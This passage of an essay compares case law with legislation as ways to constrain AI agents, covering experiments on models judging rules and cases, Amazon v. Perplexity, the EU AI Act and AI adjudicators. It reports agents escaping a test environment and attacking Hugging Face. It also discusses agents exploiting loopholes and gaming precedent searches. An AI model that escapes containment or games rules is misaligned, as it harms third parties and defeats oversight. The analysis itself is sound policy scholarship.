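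With the rule method, a person or a language model read the written guidelines and decided. With the case method, software retrieved the 15 past cases whose text was most similar to the new case. The person or model marked each one as a precedent or as not applicable, and the precedents determined the decision. Chen and Zhang counted a decision as accurate if it matched what the community or group had decided.

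| Group | Gain from cases over rules, people deciding | Gain from cases over rules, language model deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, seen but not targeted | 16.7 points | 23.6 points |
| Toxicity, seen and targeted | 19.1 points | 20.8 points |
| Reddit, Coronavirus | 23.3 points | 23.9 points |
| Reddit, Games | 16.0 points | 32.9 points |
| Reddit, AmItheAsshole | 3.3 points (not significant) | 10.6 points (not significant) |

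These gains are large in percentage points, and they depended on the precedents being binding. After marking the precedents, the human participants also gave their own decision, which could depart from the precedents. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on the guidelines. In AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their conduct and which was again the exception, free decisions were 20 points more accurate than those based on the guidelines. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators' tolerance of doubtful posts may explain this. They did not test free decisions by the language model because the cases would not all fit into one prompt.

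The comparison favours cases partly because the past cases came from the same communities and groups as the correct answers, so they contained information about unwritten norms that the guidelines lacked. The result is good evidence that cases can convey such norms to a model. It is weaker evidence about constraints on agents, where the aim is to protect non-principals and a group's past decisions may be the problem.

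The method also uses no stated reasons. A past case either counts as a precedent or doesn't, so the experiment can't show whether a model would respect the ranking that the reason account requires. Nobody in the experiment was trying to escape a precedent, either. Because the software searched by similarity of text, an agent might be able to word a contract so that the search returned only favourable cases. Chen and Zhang expect rules and cases to work best together, but they didn't test a combination.

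### When the text and the purpose disagree

Following a precedent often means applying its purpose to facts that its words don't quite fit. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) tested something close to this with everyday rules. One rule bans shoes in a flat to keep the floor clean. Wearing brand-new shoes inside breaks the rule's text but not its purpose. Walking in barefoot with filthy feet is a loophole, because it complies with the text but defeats the purpose.

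Across five experiments and 13 models, a rule's text and purpose both affected whether models, like human participants, judged that someone had broken it. To check that the models weren't repeating published answers, Nunes and colleagues wrote new scenarios that became public only after the first four models had finished training. People relied slightly less on the text in the new scenarios than in the old ones, which the researchers hadn't expected, and all four models shifted in the same direction. In a second group of models, the typical correlation with human judgments was about 0.9.

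The models agreed closely with people but were not strict about loopholes. In one experiment with models from 2024, when someone had followed a rule's text but defeated its purpose, Claude 3 judged that they had broken the rule in about a fifth of cases, and Gemini 1.5 Pro in just under half. When someone had broken only the text, Claude 3 almost always found a violation. People in the original version of this experiment also gave the text more weight than the purpose. They may simply use "broke the rule" to refer mainly to the text, so an adjudicator that asks a model whether someone broke a rule could miss many loopholes. Asking whether the conduct defeated the rule's purpose might work better, although these experiments didn't compare the two questions.

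Nunes and colleagues tested five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Most gave much the same answers at every level, but Claude Sonnet 5 relied somewhat less on the text as its effort increased.

The scenarios were short and stated each rule's purpose, but in the flat sale, the seller's agent would dispute what the constraint was for and whether a discount of 50 met it. Kolt and colleagues think that AI systems cannot yet make the complex normative judgments that reasoning from precedent requires. The results on shoes and dogs don't refute this view, because no model had to decide whether a new fact was a good reason to depart from an earlier ruling.

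## Which corrects its mistakes better, case law or legislation?

Some precedents turn out to be mistakes, such as the ruling that let a seller's agent answer a question about damp by advising a survey. To correct such a mistake, somebody has to notice the harm, bring it to an institution that can change the norm, and persuade that institution to adopt a better one. Correcting a mistaken clause in a code takes the same steps, but the institution is a legislature.

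The theories about which institution does this better concern human courts and parliaments, and researchers have seldom tested them.

### What a court learns from disputes

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known argument for judge-made law. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that no central authority can collect the "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place" that people use in their daily dealings. He applied a similar idea to law in the first volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973). A judge needs to find out what the people in one dispute could reasonably expect of each other, without having to understand the whole housing market, and the rule she states may then suit practices that no legislator has studied. For example, a buyer who complains about the survey advice can tell the adjudicator that buyers now ignore it, a fact the legislature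 may not know.

The argument depends on the relevant knowledge reaching the adjudicator. A seller's agent that kept its photographs from the buyer will also keep them from the adjudicator, unless somebody can compel it to hand them over. The argument also depends on people having settled expectations, which is doubtful when agents do something new. Hayek himself accepted that case law can develop badly and that judges may then find it hard to correct, because people have relied on the earlier decisions. He thought a legislature should step in when that happens.

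In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) uses Hayek's argument to oppose special statutes for AI. He argues that legislators can't gather the information they need to regulate a fast-moving technology, and that the general law of fraud, negligence and contract already covers most of the harm. Relying on general law works only if it covers the new conduct. A bare ban on material falsehoods did not cover the half-truths in the flat sale, so somebody had to extend it.

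Cuéllar (2019), then a justice of the Supreme Court of California, argued in *A Common Law for the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that the common law already regulates AI as a backstop, and should do so. Courts had faced related questions for decades. An Arizona court, for example, had to decide whether a transport company should pay punitive damages for not using information technology to stop its drivers working excessive hours. Cuéllar expects similar disputes over whether a driver reasonably relied on a car's autopilot, or whether an organisation should have left a safety question to a neural network.

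His argument requires an AI system involved in human decisions to be explainable enough for society to discuss how it makes important choices and to revise the process. Cuéllar calls one version of this "relational non-arbitrariness". Without an explanation, an adjudicator might learn that the agent showed the flat only in August, but not whether it did so to avoid the damp season or to fit in with the owner's holiday.

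### Why bad precedents might attract more challenges

Hayek's argument is about how judges find good rules. Two articles from 1977 each offer a reason why bad precedents might disappear even if judges make no special effort to find good ones: *Why Is the Common Law Efficient?* by the economist Paul Rubin and *The Common Law Process and the Selection of Efficient Rules* by the legal scholar George Priest. Both call a precedent inefficient if another rule would leave the people it affects better off in total. An inefficient precedent causes larger losses, so people have more reason to go to court over it, and each new case gives a judge a chance to replace it.

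A small reconstruction shows how strong this effect could be. Let b be the yearly chance that somebody challenges a bad precedent, g the yearly chance that somebody challenges a good one, and h the chance that the judge who hears a challenge chooses the good rule. In the long run, the good rule is in force for a share of the time equal to

bh / (bh + g(1 − h))

If judges choose by tossing a coin (h = 0.5) and people challenge bad precedents three times as often as good ones (b = 0.3 and g = 0.1), the good rule is in force 75 per cent of the time. Even if judges choose the bad rule in three cases out of four, the good rule is in force half the time.

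The result depends on bad precedents being challenged more often than good ones, which may not happen when the harm is hidden. Many buyers who receive the stock survey advice, for example, never learn that the agent had photographs of the damp. If hidden harm lowers b to 0.05 while g stays at 0.1, judges who decide by coin toss keep the good rule in force only a third of the time. The calculation also assumes that a judge who hears a challenge is free to replace the precedent. The more strictly judges are bound by precedent, the less often a challenge will change the rule.

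Rubin also noted that his argument works best when both sides have a lasting interest in the precedent. Suppose that in each sale the survey ruling costs the buyer 300 on average and benefits the seller by 100, so it is inefficient. A firm that sells 1,000 flats a year gains 100,000 a year from the ruling, while someone who will buy only one flat has 300 at stake. The firm can afford better lawyers, or can pay the buyers with the strongest complaints to drop them. In such cases, Rubin expected the law to move towards whatever suits the party with the lasting interest, whether or not that is efficient.

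Settlements are also a problem for Priest's version, because they create no precedent. Jamison and Chelle (2026), in *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms*, describe a US discrimination case against iTutorGroup, whose AI hiring system screened out older applicants. They take the case to mean that employers remain responsible for such systems. But it was settled, so no later court has to follow it.

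### How distinguishing could improve the law

*The Evolution of Common Law* (2007), by the economists Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer, starts from the premise that judges may be biased. In their model, an appeal judge can't discard a precedent she dislikes, but with some effort she can distinguish it by making the outcome depend on an additional fact.

Suppose an adjudicator who sympathises with buyers holds sellers liable for any hidden defect that costs more than 500 to repair. The next adjudicator sympathises with sellers and would like to protect them more generally, but she can only distinguish a case in which the buyer had already received a surveyor's report on the wall. Although she does this to help sellers, the law now takes account of two relevant facts, how serious the defect was and what the buyer knew. Gennaioli and Shleifer conclude that such changes improve the law on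 average, because opposing biases tend to cancel out while the additional information remains.

*Overruling and the Instability of Law* (2007), by the same authors, models judges who replace precedents instead of adding to them. As a result, the law in the model swings between judges' preferences and rarely settles on an efficient rule.

The favourable result requires that adjudicators have different biases and that the additional facts bear on the harm. If every adjudicator trusts survey advice too much, later rulings will repeat the error. Manufactured distinctions, such as the stock disclaimer, threaten the favourable result more directly because they complicate the law without making it more accurate.

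### A test on 461 decisions

In *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (2010), Anthony Niblett, Richard Posner and Shleifer tested whether case law settles into stable rules. They studied the economic loss rule, under which a person who suffers only financial loss from someone else's carelessness usually can't sue for negligence and has to rely on a contract. A passer-by hurt when a badly built wall collapses can sue the builder, but a later owner who only has to pay for repairs usually can't, unless she has a contract with him.

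"The Evolution of a Legal Rule" examines 461 appeal decisions by US state courts between 1970 and 2005 on the economic loss rule in construction disputes. The rule generally bars tort claims for purely financial losses. The law did not converge on a stable position, and it developed differently in different states. The plaintiffs' claims, the relative economic power of the parties, and federal decisions that did not bind the state courts all influenced how it developed.

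The study covered one rule in one industry and didn't compare courts with legislatures. Convergence is also a poor measure of quality, because every state could adopt the same bad rule. Still, the evolutionary theories should do well in commercial disputes like these between builders and owners, so the result counts against relying on case law to correct itself. The influence of economic power is roughly what Rubin's model of one-sided interests predicts.

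### Punishing first and explaining afterwards

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham objected to judge-made law even when the judges were right. In *Truth versus Ashhurst*, written in 1792, he said judges make law "just as a man makes laws for his dog". The owner waits until the dog does something he dislikes and then beats it. Bentham thought people likewise learn what judge-made law forbids only when a judge punishes someone for doing it.

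Correcting a precedent makes this worse. Suppose a later adjudicator overrules the survey ruling in a case where the seller relied on it. The seller bears the loss from the earlier adjudicator's mistake if the new rule is applied to her, and the buyer bears it if not.

Courts sometimes announce a new rule for future cases only. The Montana Supreme Court did this in a dispute between the Great Northern Railway and the Sunburst oil company. A precedent entitled customers to recover excessive freight charges. The court decided that the precedent was wrong, but still made the railway pay because the precedent had been in force when the goods were shipped. In 1932 the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution allowed this.

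The railway had persuaded the court to change the law and still lost. If this always happened, few people would pay to bring the challenges to bad precedents that Rubin and Priest's mechanism depends on. A legislature can more easily correct a rule without holding anyone liable for past conduct. For example, it can repeal the survey rule from next January without ordering anyone to pay for past sales, although past buyers then receive nothing.

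Bentham complained that under case law, people learn that an act is forbidden only after they have done it. AI agents that predict rulings well would weaken this complaint in familiar kinds of dispute, but they have the least precedent to work from when the conduct is new. Legislation gives no better notice in those cases until a statute covers the conduct.

### Interests outside the courtroom

*The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, published in 1978 after his death, describes disputes that a trial handles badly. One example is a will that left a collection of paintings to two museums "in equal shares". Whether a museum wants one painting may depend on which others it receives, so a judge can't assign the paintings one at a time. Fuller called such problems polycentric and compared them to a spider's web, where pulling one strand changes the tension in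 all the others.

When agents bid for concert tickets, a ruling on one dispute would often affect people who took no part in it. Suppose one fan complains that another fan's agent bought 40 tickets, and an adjudicator limits each agent to four. Large families now need several agents, resellers divide their orders between accounts, and the promoter changes the prices. If the limit proves to be a mistake, the next case may again involve only two fans, so the adjudicator may not learn how the limit affected everyone else.

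A legislature can hear from all these groups and change several provisions at once. But Fuller thought management or bargaining suited polycentric problems better, and he accepted that almost every dispute is polycentric to some degree.

Frederick Schauer argued in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006) that a concrete dispute can also mislead a judge about what a rule will do, because people overestimate how typical a vivid case is. Lawyers often assume that such a dispute helps her see the rule's effects. But an adjudicator who has just seen the photographs of the damp might require sellers' agents to disclose every past defect. If only one sale in 500 involves that kind of concealment, the other 499 buyers receive reports that don't help them. Those buyers are only mildly inconvenienced, so they won't bring the cases that would correct the adjudicator's impression.

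Legislatures react to vivid cases too. The United Kingdom passed its Dangerous Dogs Act in 1991 within months of several widely reported attacks, and critics have cited it ever since as an example of hasty lawmaking. Dickinson finds a recurring sequence of wonder, fear and legislation in responses to technologies from the printing press to chatbots. But a legislature can find out how common a problem is by commissioning a survey or holding hearings, while a judge depends largely on what the parties and other interested groups present.

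Legislatures also have a democratic mandate. Voters can remove representatives who strike the wrong balance between protecting buyers and speeding up sales. Dickinson replies that large technology companies will strongly influence the drafting of the statutes meant to restrain them, since each company has far more at stake than any one member of the public. Rubin found the same imbalance in litigation, so it gives neither institution an obvious advantage.

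### A code that tried to foresee everything

Prussia's legislators tried to leave judges nothing to decide when they wrote the General State Laws of 1794. The resulting code had roughly 19,000 provisions and was so detailed that one required healthy mothers to breastfeed their own children.

The drafters also restricted interpretation. A judge had to follow the words, their context and the law's most immediate and certain purpose. If the meaning was still doubtful, he had to submit the question to a law commission, without naming the parties, and apply its answer. In theory this was a good way to correct mistakes, because people who could fix the law for the whole country would learn of each gap. But the references delayed lawsuits, and in 1798, four years after the code took effect, Prussia told its judges to interpret doubtful provisions themselves.

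Much of the code remained in force until 1900, so its history is stronger evidence against forbidding interpretation than against having a code. A much faster commission might have kept up with the questions. But 19,000 provisions written by capable lawyers still left enough doubtful cases to make the procedure unworkable, even in a society that changed far more slowly than one full of AI agents would.

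### What US courts have decided about a shopping agent

Courts and legislatures now have to deal with new conduct by AI agents. The US case that has advanced furthest is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent that can shop for the user. The shopper is the agent's principal, and Amazon is a non-principal that wants to keep the agent out of its store.

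According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before the browser's release that it did not authorise such products, and Perplexity declined to give the agent a label that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued on 4 November 2025, relying mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal statute that prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation.

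On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. Courthouse News reported that she found strong evidence Perplexity accessed accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon". The order never took effect because the courts put it on hold during the appeal, according to *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026).

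The appeal went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. At the June hearing, one judge said the 1986 statute was "not really built" to consider AI, according to a report republished by Stockopedia. Another said much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy.

On 4 August, nine months after Amazon sued, the court vacated the injunction. It held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers with the agent's help. Comet runs on the user's machine. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site, but those servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The statute applies to a person who accesses a computer, and the court considered the agent a tool, however advanced.

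Two earlier cases reached different results. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for causing messages to be sent through Facebook, but assumed without much analysis that the company had accessed Facebook's servers. In *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a lower court found that a browser extension did not gain access by passively collecting data already on the user's computer. Perplexity's agent was more active than that extension, but the court in Perplexity's case treated the absence of direct contact between servers as decisive.

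In Gennaioli and Shleifer's terms, the court added a fact on which the outcome depends. Whether that fact bears on the harm is less clear. Amazon objected that the agent did not identify itself, and an agent can hide its identity whichever machine contacts the shop. Developers can also choose which machine that is. Within weeks of the ruling, lawyers were advising clients on how to avoid liability under it. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) recommends that operators not connect their own systems directly to the sites their agents use.

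The decision also shows the value of evidence from outsiders. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court found the clearest account of how the software worked in a brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and other groups that were not parties. Such briefs partly answer Fuller, but only organisations that know about a case and can afford lawyers submit them.

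The court also shared Bentham's concern about notice, which influenced the result. Because the statute creates crimes as well, the court followed the principle that ambiguities count against liability, and it worried that Amazon's reading might make ordinary users criminals. Courts that take fair warning seriously will often decline to extend an old prohibition to new conduct. That protects people from punishment they couldn't have foreseen, but leaves the non-principal to look for another remedy.

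Amazon looked for one in contract law, which the court had expressly left open. On 10 September the Ninth Circuit refused another request from Amazon to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had also begun to block Muse, a shopping agent from Meta, with a notice telling customers that unauthorised agents violate its conditions of use.

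On 1 December a federal judge dismissed part of Amazon's amended complaint against Perplexity but allowed claims about the agent on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). By then, nearly thirteen months after Amazon sued, no court had made a final ruling on whether Perplexity was liable on any claim.

Much can change after such an appeal, as it did in an earlier dispute, *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. The Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that collecting public data from a website did not breach the same hacking statute. Ropes & Gray note that the lower court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and that the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

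### Other disputes over AI

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which agents running the company's experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Arab48's *وكلاء ذكاء اصطناعي يخرجون عن السيطرة* (2026) reports that the state alleges public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out although other developers have reported similar incidents. Both claims rest on broad standards far older than AI agents, which is how Cuéllar expected the law to respond, but no court has yet ruled on whether those standards apply to the incident.

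Legislators reacted sooner. On 1 October, less than three months after the attack, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced an AI Agent Accountability Act. The bill could make companies that build or run agents civilly and criminally liable when those agents hack something, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). It has not become law, and it responds to one spectacular incident, so Schauer's warning about vivid cases applies to the senators as much as to a judge.

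Courts in countries with codified law also extend old norms to new situations. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that the court rejected the defence that users could check the information themselves and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business activities.

### How the European code has fared

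The European Union chose to legislate in advance. The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its most demanding provisions cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess whether people can repay a loan. Providers of these systems have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible.

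The first draft of the EU AI Act contained no provisions on general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nineteen months after the proposal, and legislators added a chapter on such models before they passed the Act. The process was slow enough for the omission to become obvious while they could still correct the text.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026 to systems in areas such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The technical standards telling companies how to comply were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, the National Law Review reported that month. It moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

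| | *Amazon v. Perplexity* | High-risk duties in the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Lawsuit, 4 November 2025 | Proposal, 21 April 2021 |
| First decision | Injunction, after 4 months | Act in force, after 3 years and 3 months |
| Revision | Appeal ruling, after 9 months | Postponement, after 5 years and 3 months |
| Position in December 2026 | No final judgment after nearly 13 months | Duties due 6 years and 7 months after the proposal, or 7 years and 3 months for regulated products |

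The court was much faster, but it had a smaller task. It interpreted the word "accesses" in an old statute, for a particular kind of software, and declined to impose a new constraint. The EU legislated for 27 countries and many industries. Other parts of the Act also took effect earlier. For example, since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. That ban might cover some versions of the flat sale.

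Once the EU decided to change the dates, it took about eight months to do so, and the change applied to everyone at once. The change corrected an unrealistic deadline, but job applicants and borrowers will wait another sixteen months for the protection. In the iTutorGroup case, US officials obtained a settlement under general discrimination law, without any AI statute. The applicants were fortunate that an older law covered what had happened to them.

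These examples modestly favor adjudication as the first response to new conduct, because a court can start from one complaint and an existing norm. They give much less reason to expect a series of rulings to produce a good norm without a legislature.

### If everyone had an equally able agent

Both sets of theories assume that some people are better than others at understanding the law, organising themselves and arguing. If every party had an equally able AI agent, some of the theories' assumptions would become more realistic and others less so.

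The imbalance Rubin describes between the firm and the buyer comes from what each has at stake, so giving them equally able agents doesn't remove it. But able agents could find one another and agree to fund one challenge to the survey ruling, with each buyer paying only if enough others join. A thousand buyers who each lose 300 together have 300,000 at stake, three times the firm's gain. Such agreements would make Rubin's more favourable case, in which both sides care about the precedent, much more common.

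Priest's mechanism might work less well here, because equally able agents with the same information will tend to agree on who would win, and so to settle. Suppose a buyer claims 1,000, both agents put her chance of winning at 60 per cent, and a trial would cost each side 200. The buyer expects to gain 400 from a trial and the seller expects to lose 800, so both prefer any settlement between those figures. If a bad precedent lowers her chance to 20 per cent, the range falls to between 0 and 400, and they still settle. The precedent reduces what every buyer receives, but no adjudicator gets a chance to reconsider it. Cheaper litigation would narrow the settlement range but not eliminate it.

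Agents of equal ability can also have unequal information. The buyer's agent in the flat sale was as capable as the seller's but had no photographs, so Hayek's argument would still depend on duties to disclose evidence. Where both sides have the facts, able opponents should make distinguishing work more as Gennaioli and Shleifer describe, because the buyer's agent can explain why a stock disclaimer shouldn't count. But even an able agent can do little about a bias that all the adjudicators share.

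The objections to case law would change as well. An opposing agent could answer Schauer's worry by showing the adjudicator how rarely a shocking case occurs. In the ticket dispute, every fan's agent could submit an argument, so Fuller's absent parties would be represented. But the adjudicator would still have no principled way to turn 100,000 arguments into a distribution of 20,000 seats. The agents might do better to bargain over the tickets among themselves, which is closer to what Fuller recommended.

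Some of the same changes would improve legislation. An agent could read every draft bill and object on its principal's behalf, so companies would find it harder to win concessions that nobody else notices. The agent could also report a harmful clause as soon as it cost its principal money. But the legislature would still have to find time to act on the reports and decide between principals whose agents argue equally well.

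## Can AI adjudicators judge well enough for their rulings to bind?

Human courts could hear only a small share of the disputes that AI agents might bring, so case law for agents would probably need AI adjudicators. A binding ruling has to meet a higher standard than one that only settles a dispute between two parties, because it also decides the cases of people who took no part in that dispute.

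Suppose an AI adjudicator gets 5 per cent of disputes about damp wrong. If it decides 1,000 of them separately, about 50 people lose a case they should have won. If its first ruling binds the other 999, there is a 5 per cent chance that all 1,000 go wrong, so the average is still 50. But agents can read a binding ruling. If it mistakenly lets sellers' agents give stock advice about surveys instead of disclosing damp, agents that used to disclose it will switch, and the mistake will affect far more sales than the original 1,000.

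An adjudicator has to apply settled law correctly, decide open questions well and give reasons that others can rely on. Most parties care mainly that settled law is applied correctly, because it covers most disputes. But new precedent comes mostly from rulings on open questions, and the reasons given determine how broadly those rulings apply. The experiments in which AI models have beaten human judges tested only the application of settled law.

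### Following settled law

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Law students had also decided it. The appeal was based on a real war crimes case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025).

The appeal had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. An adjudicator who follows the law should respond to the precedent and ignore how the defendant is portrayed. GPT-4o did so, as the students had. The professional judges did the opposite, responding to sympathy rather than precedent. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked.

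*Silicon Formalism* (2026) tested GPT-5 on a problem that 61 federal judges had decided in an experiment by Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann. Two people from the same state have a car accident in another state, and a court in a third state has to choose which state's law applies. A Wyoming court must follow a rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court must follow a standard and apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both people live.

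GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, under both the rule and the standard, according to a French account of the study, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*. The judges did so in a reported 52 per cent of cases. They followed the rule more often than the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant. Which party was more sympathetic had no significant effect on either the judges or the model.

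This is good evidence that a strong model can apply a known legal test to clear facts. It is weaker evidence on whether the model handles standards as well as rules. The rule and the standard in the experiment point to different states' laws, so a judge who followed the Wyoming rule more readily may have done so because of its content rather than its precision. The South Dakota standard also worked much like a rule once the experimenters had decided that a shared home state settles the matter.

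The human score probably understates what courts achieve, since judges have clerks to research technical points and lawyers to correct them.

### Were the judges wrong to depart from the law?

Posner and Saran don't conclude that the models are better judges. In a passage that the US bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes, they call the apparent weakness of human judges a strength, because people can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome. They also argue that if GPT-4o decides as students do, and professionals are better judges than students, then GPT-4o is a worse judge than the professionals.

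That argument assumes the professionals exercised good judgment in these cases, which neither experiment measured. A sympathetic portrait might be a reason for mercy, but it is a poor reason to doubt that a conviction was legally sound. In the accident problem, the judges' departures did not follow sympathy, and some were errors. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on Eric Posner's April 2026 lecture, mentions mistakes of fact and law.

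The flat sale is a stronger case for departing from the letter of a norm. Under the original ban on material falsehoods, a strict formalist would probably find for the seller because every sentence was true. Agents looking for loopholes could exploit an adjudicator who always decided this way. Following precedent faithfully is different from reading a text literally, so GPT-5 might still have ruled against the seller for telling a half-truth. But there is reason to worry, because Nunes and colleagues found that several models gave a rule's wording more weight than its purpose.

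Formalism also protects non-principals in some disputes. If sympathy can move an adjudicator, a seller's agent will learn to mention that the owner is a widow selling to pay for her care. An adjudicator that ignores the owner's hardship but notices a half-truth would be better than either kind of adjudicator in Posner and Saran's experiments.

### Questions with no settled answer

In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication*, 2026), Eric Alston and William Lehr describe three kinds of case that lack a settled answer. Some are novel, such as a dispute over an agent that schedules every viewing by weather forecast. In others the facts are clear but the norm is imprecise, so people can agree on what the agent said and still disagree about whether it misled the buyer. The rest require weighing values that have no common scale, such as the buyer's safety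 and a tenant's privacy.

Such cases have no answer key, so nobody can measure how often a model decides them correctly. Researchers can still test whether a model gives the same answer twice, and whether it changes its answer for reasons that should not matter.

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) drew 500 hard questions from real cases and repeatedly asked leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which side should win. The same model sometimes named different winners when asked the same question again, even on the setting that makes its output as predictable as possible.

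*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested newer models on 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. At least one judge had dissented in each. When the large commercial models saw only the facts and the legal question, they gave their most common answer 89 to 97 per cent of the time. When they also saw arguments for both sides, swapping the order of the parties changed their choice of winner in 11 to 18 per cent of trials. The worst small model changed its choice in 58 per cent.

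If the first ruling on a new question binds later ones, the norm for every later sale could depend on whose argument the adjudicator read first. An order swap that changes the winner in one case in eight is therefore serious. A legal system could run each case in both orders and decline to set precedent when the results differ, which would cost little with AI adjudicators.

A stable model may still be a poor source of law. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five leading AI systems gave 158,388 pieces of advice about breaking a contract. The promisor has a more profitable offer elsewhere and can pay the other side enough to leave it no worse off. Legal scholars have argued for decades about whether breaking the contract is acceptable in this situation. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100 per cent of the time and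 Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 per cent.

The models were advising a party and might have answered differently as judges. Still, either model would have looked very consistent if tested alone. A legislature that appointed one of them to decide contract disputes could settle a contested policy question by choosing a supplier, perhaps without noticing.

### How consistent are human judges?

Human judges disagree with one another too. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail cases from Harris County, Texas, in which 21 magistrates decided whether to release someone without requiring cash. Given similar cases, a magistrate reached the same result 76 per cent of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent. One pair disagreed in 94 per cent of cases where the defendant was 24 or younger.

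Manchanda and colleagues also tried to reproduce each magistrate's decisions with a short chain of yes-or-no questions about matters such as age and past warrants. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, such a chain matched at least 85 per cent of the decisions. This result probably overstates how rule-like the magistrates are, because the researchers had first set aside the decisions that no good formula could explain, between 2 and 33 per cent of each magistrate's total. The magistrates also refused release without cash in 82.5 per cent of all cases, so a formula that always predicted refusal would have been right that often.

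The decisions that no formula explained are more interesting for precedent. The researchers read the records for a sample of these decisions, and every one involved a data error, charges from elsewhere or some detail of the case that the database didn't include. So at least some of the apparent inconsistency came from magistrates responding to facts. An AI adjudicator that saw only the database would have ruled more uniformly but missed those facts.

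As in the contract experiment, each judge is fairly predictable, but the judges differ from one another. This suggests that disagreement among AI adjudicators is not enough reason to reject them. But bail rulings of this kind don't bind later magistrates, and human legal systems leave precedent mostly to appeal courts, where several judges hear full argument and publish their reasons. To set precedent, AI adjudicators would need to match those courts, which is a higher standard than matching a magistrate with a heavy caseload.

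### Does a persuasive opinion show good judgment?

*Chief Justice Robots* (2019), by the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, proposes a test for whether an AI system can judge hard cases. A panel of experts would compare the AI's opinions with those of human judges, without knowing which were which. If the AI's opinions persuaded the panel at least as well as the average judge's, Volokh would consider it good enough to judge, however it reached them. He chose persuasion over correctness as the measure because people don't agree on the right answers to hard cases.

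This is attractive for precedent because later adjudicators work from the published opinion and can't see what the judge was thinking. They can follow sound reasons whether or not the judge believed them.

Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), reject persuasiveness as a measure. They argue that people accept a judge's opinion as legitimate because it normally reflects reasoning from the legal materials to a conclusion. A language model can produce the same kind of text without that reasoning, so the text is no longer good evidence that anyone did it. They also object that small changes to the model, its settings or the prompt can reverse the results of published experiments with AI interpretation, and they compare relying on one answer to running a consumer survey with a single respondent.

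In his lecture, Posner raised the related problem that a model's legal arguments may be plausible without being the reasons for its decision. Human judges don't always disclose their real reasons either. Models learn law largely from published opinions, which Posner calls the "official story", so they may reproduce how judges justify decisions without learning how judges make them.

Suttle and Lillis's experiment shows why this matters even to someone who cares only about the text. With the best models, the order in which the adjudicator read the arguments still changed the outcome in more than a tenth of trials. No adjudicator would write that the buyer won because it read the buyer's argument first, so the stated reasons in those trials could not have fully explained the outcome. A seller's agent that relied on those reasons would sometimes lose a later case identical in every respect the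 opinion mentioned.

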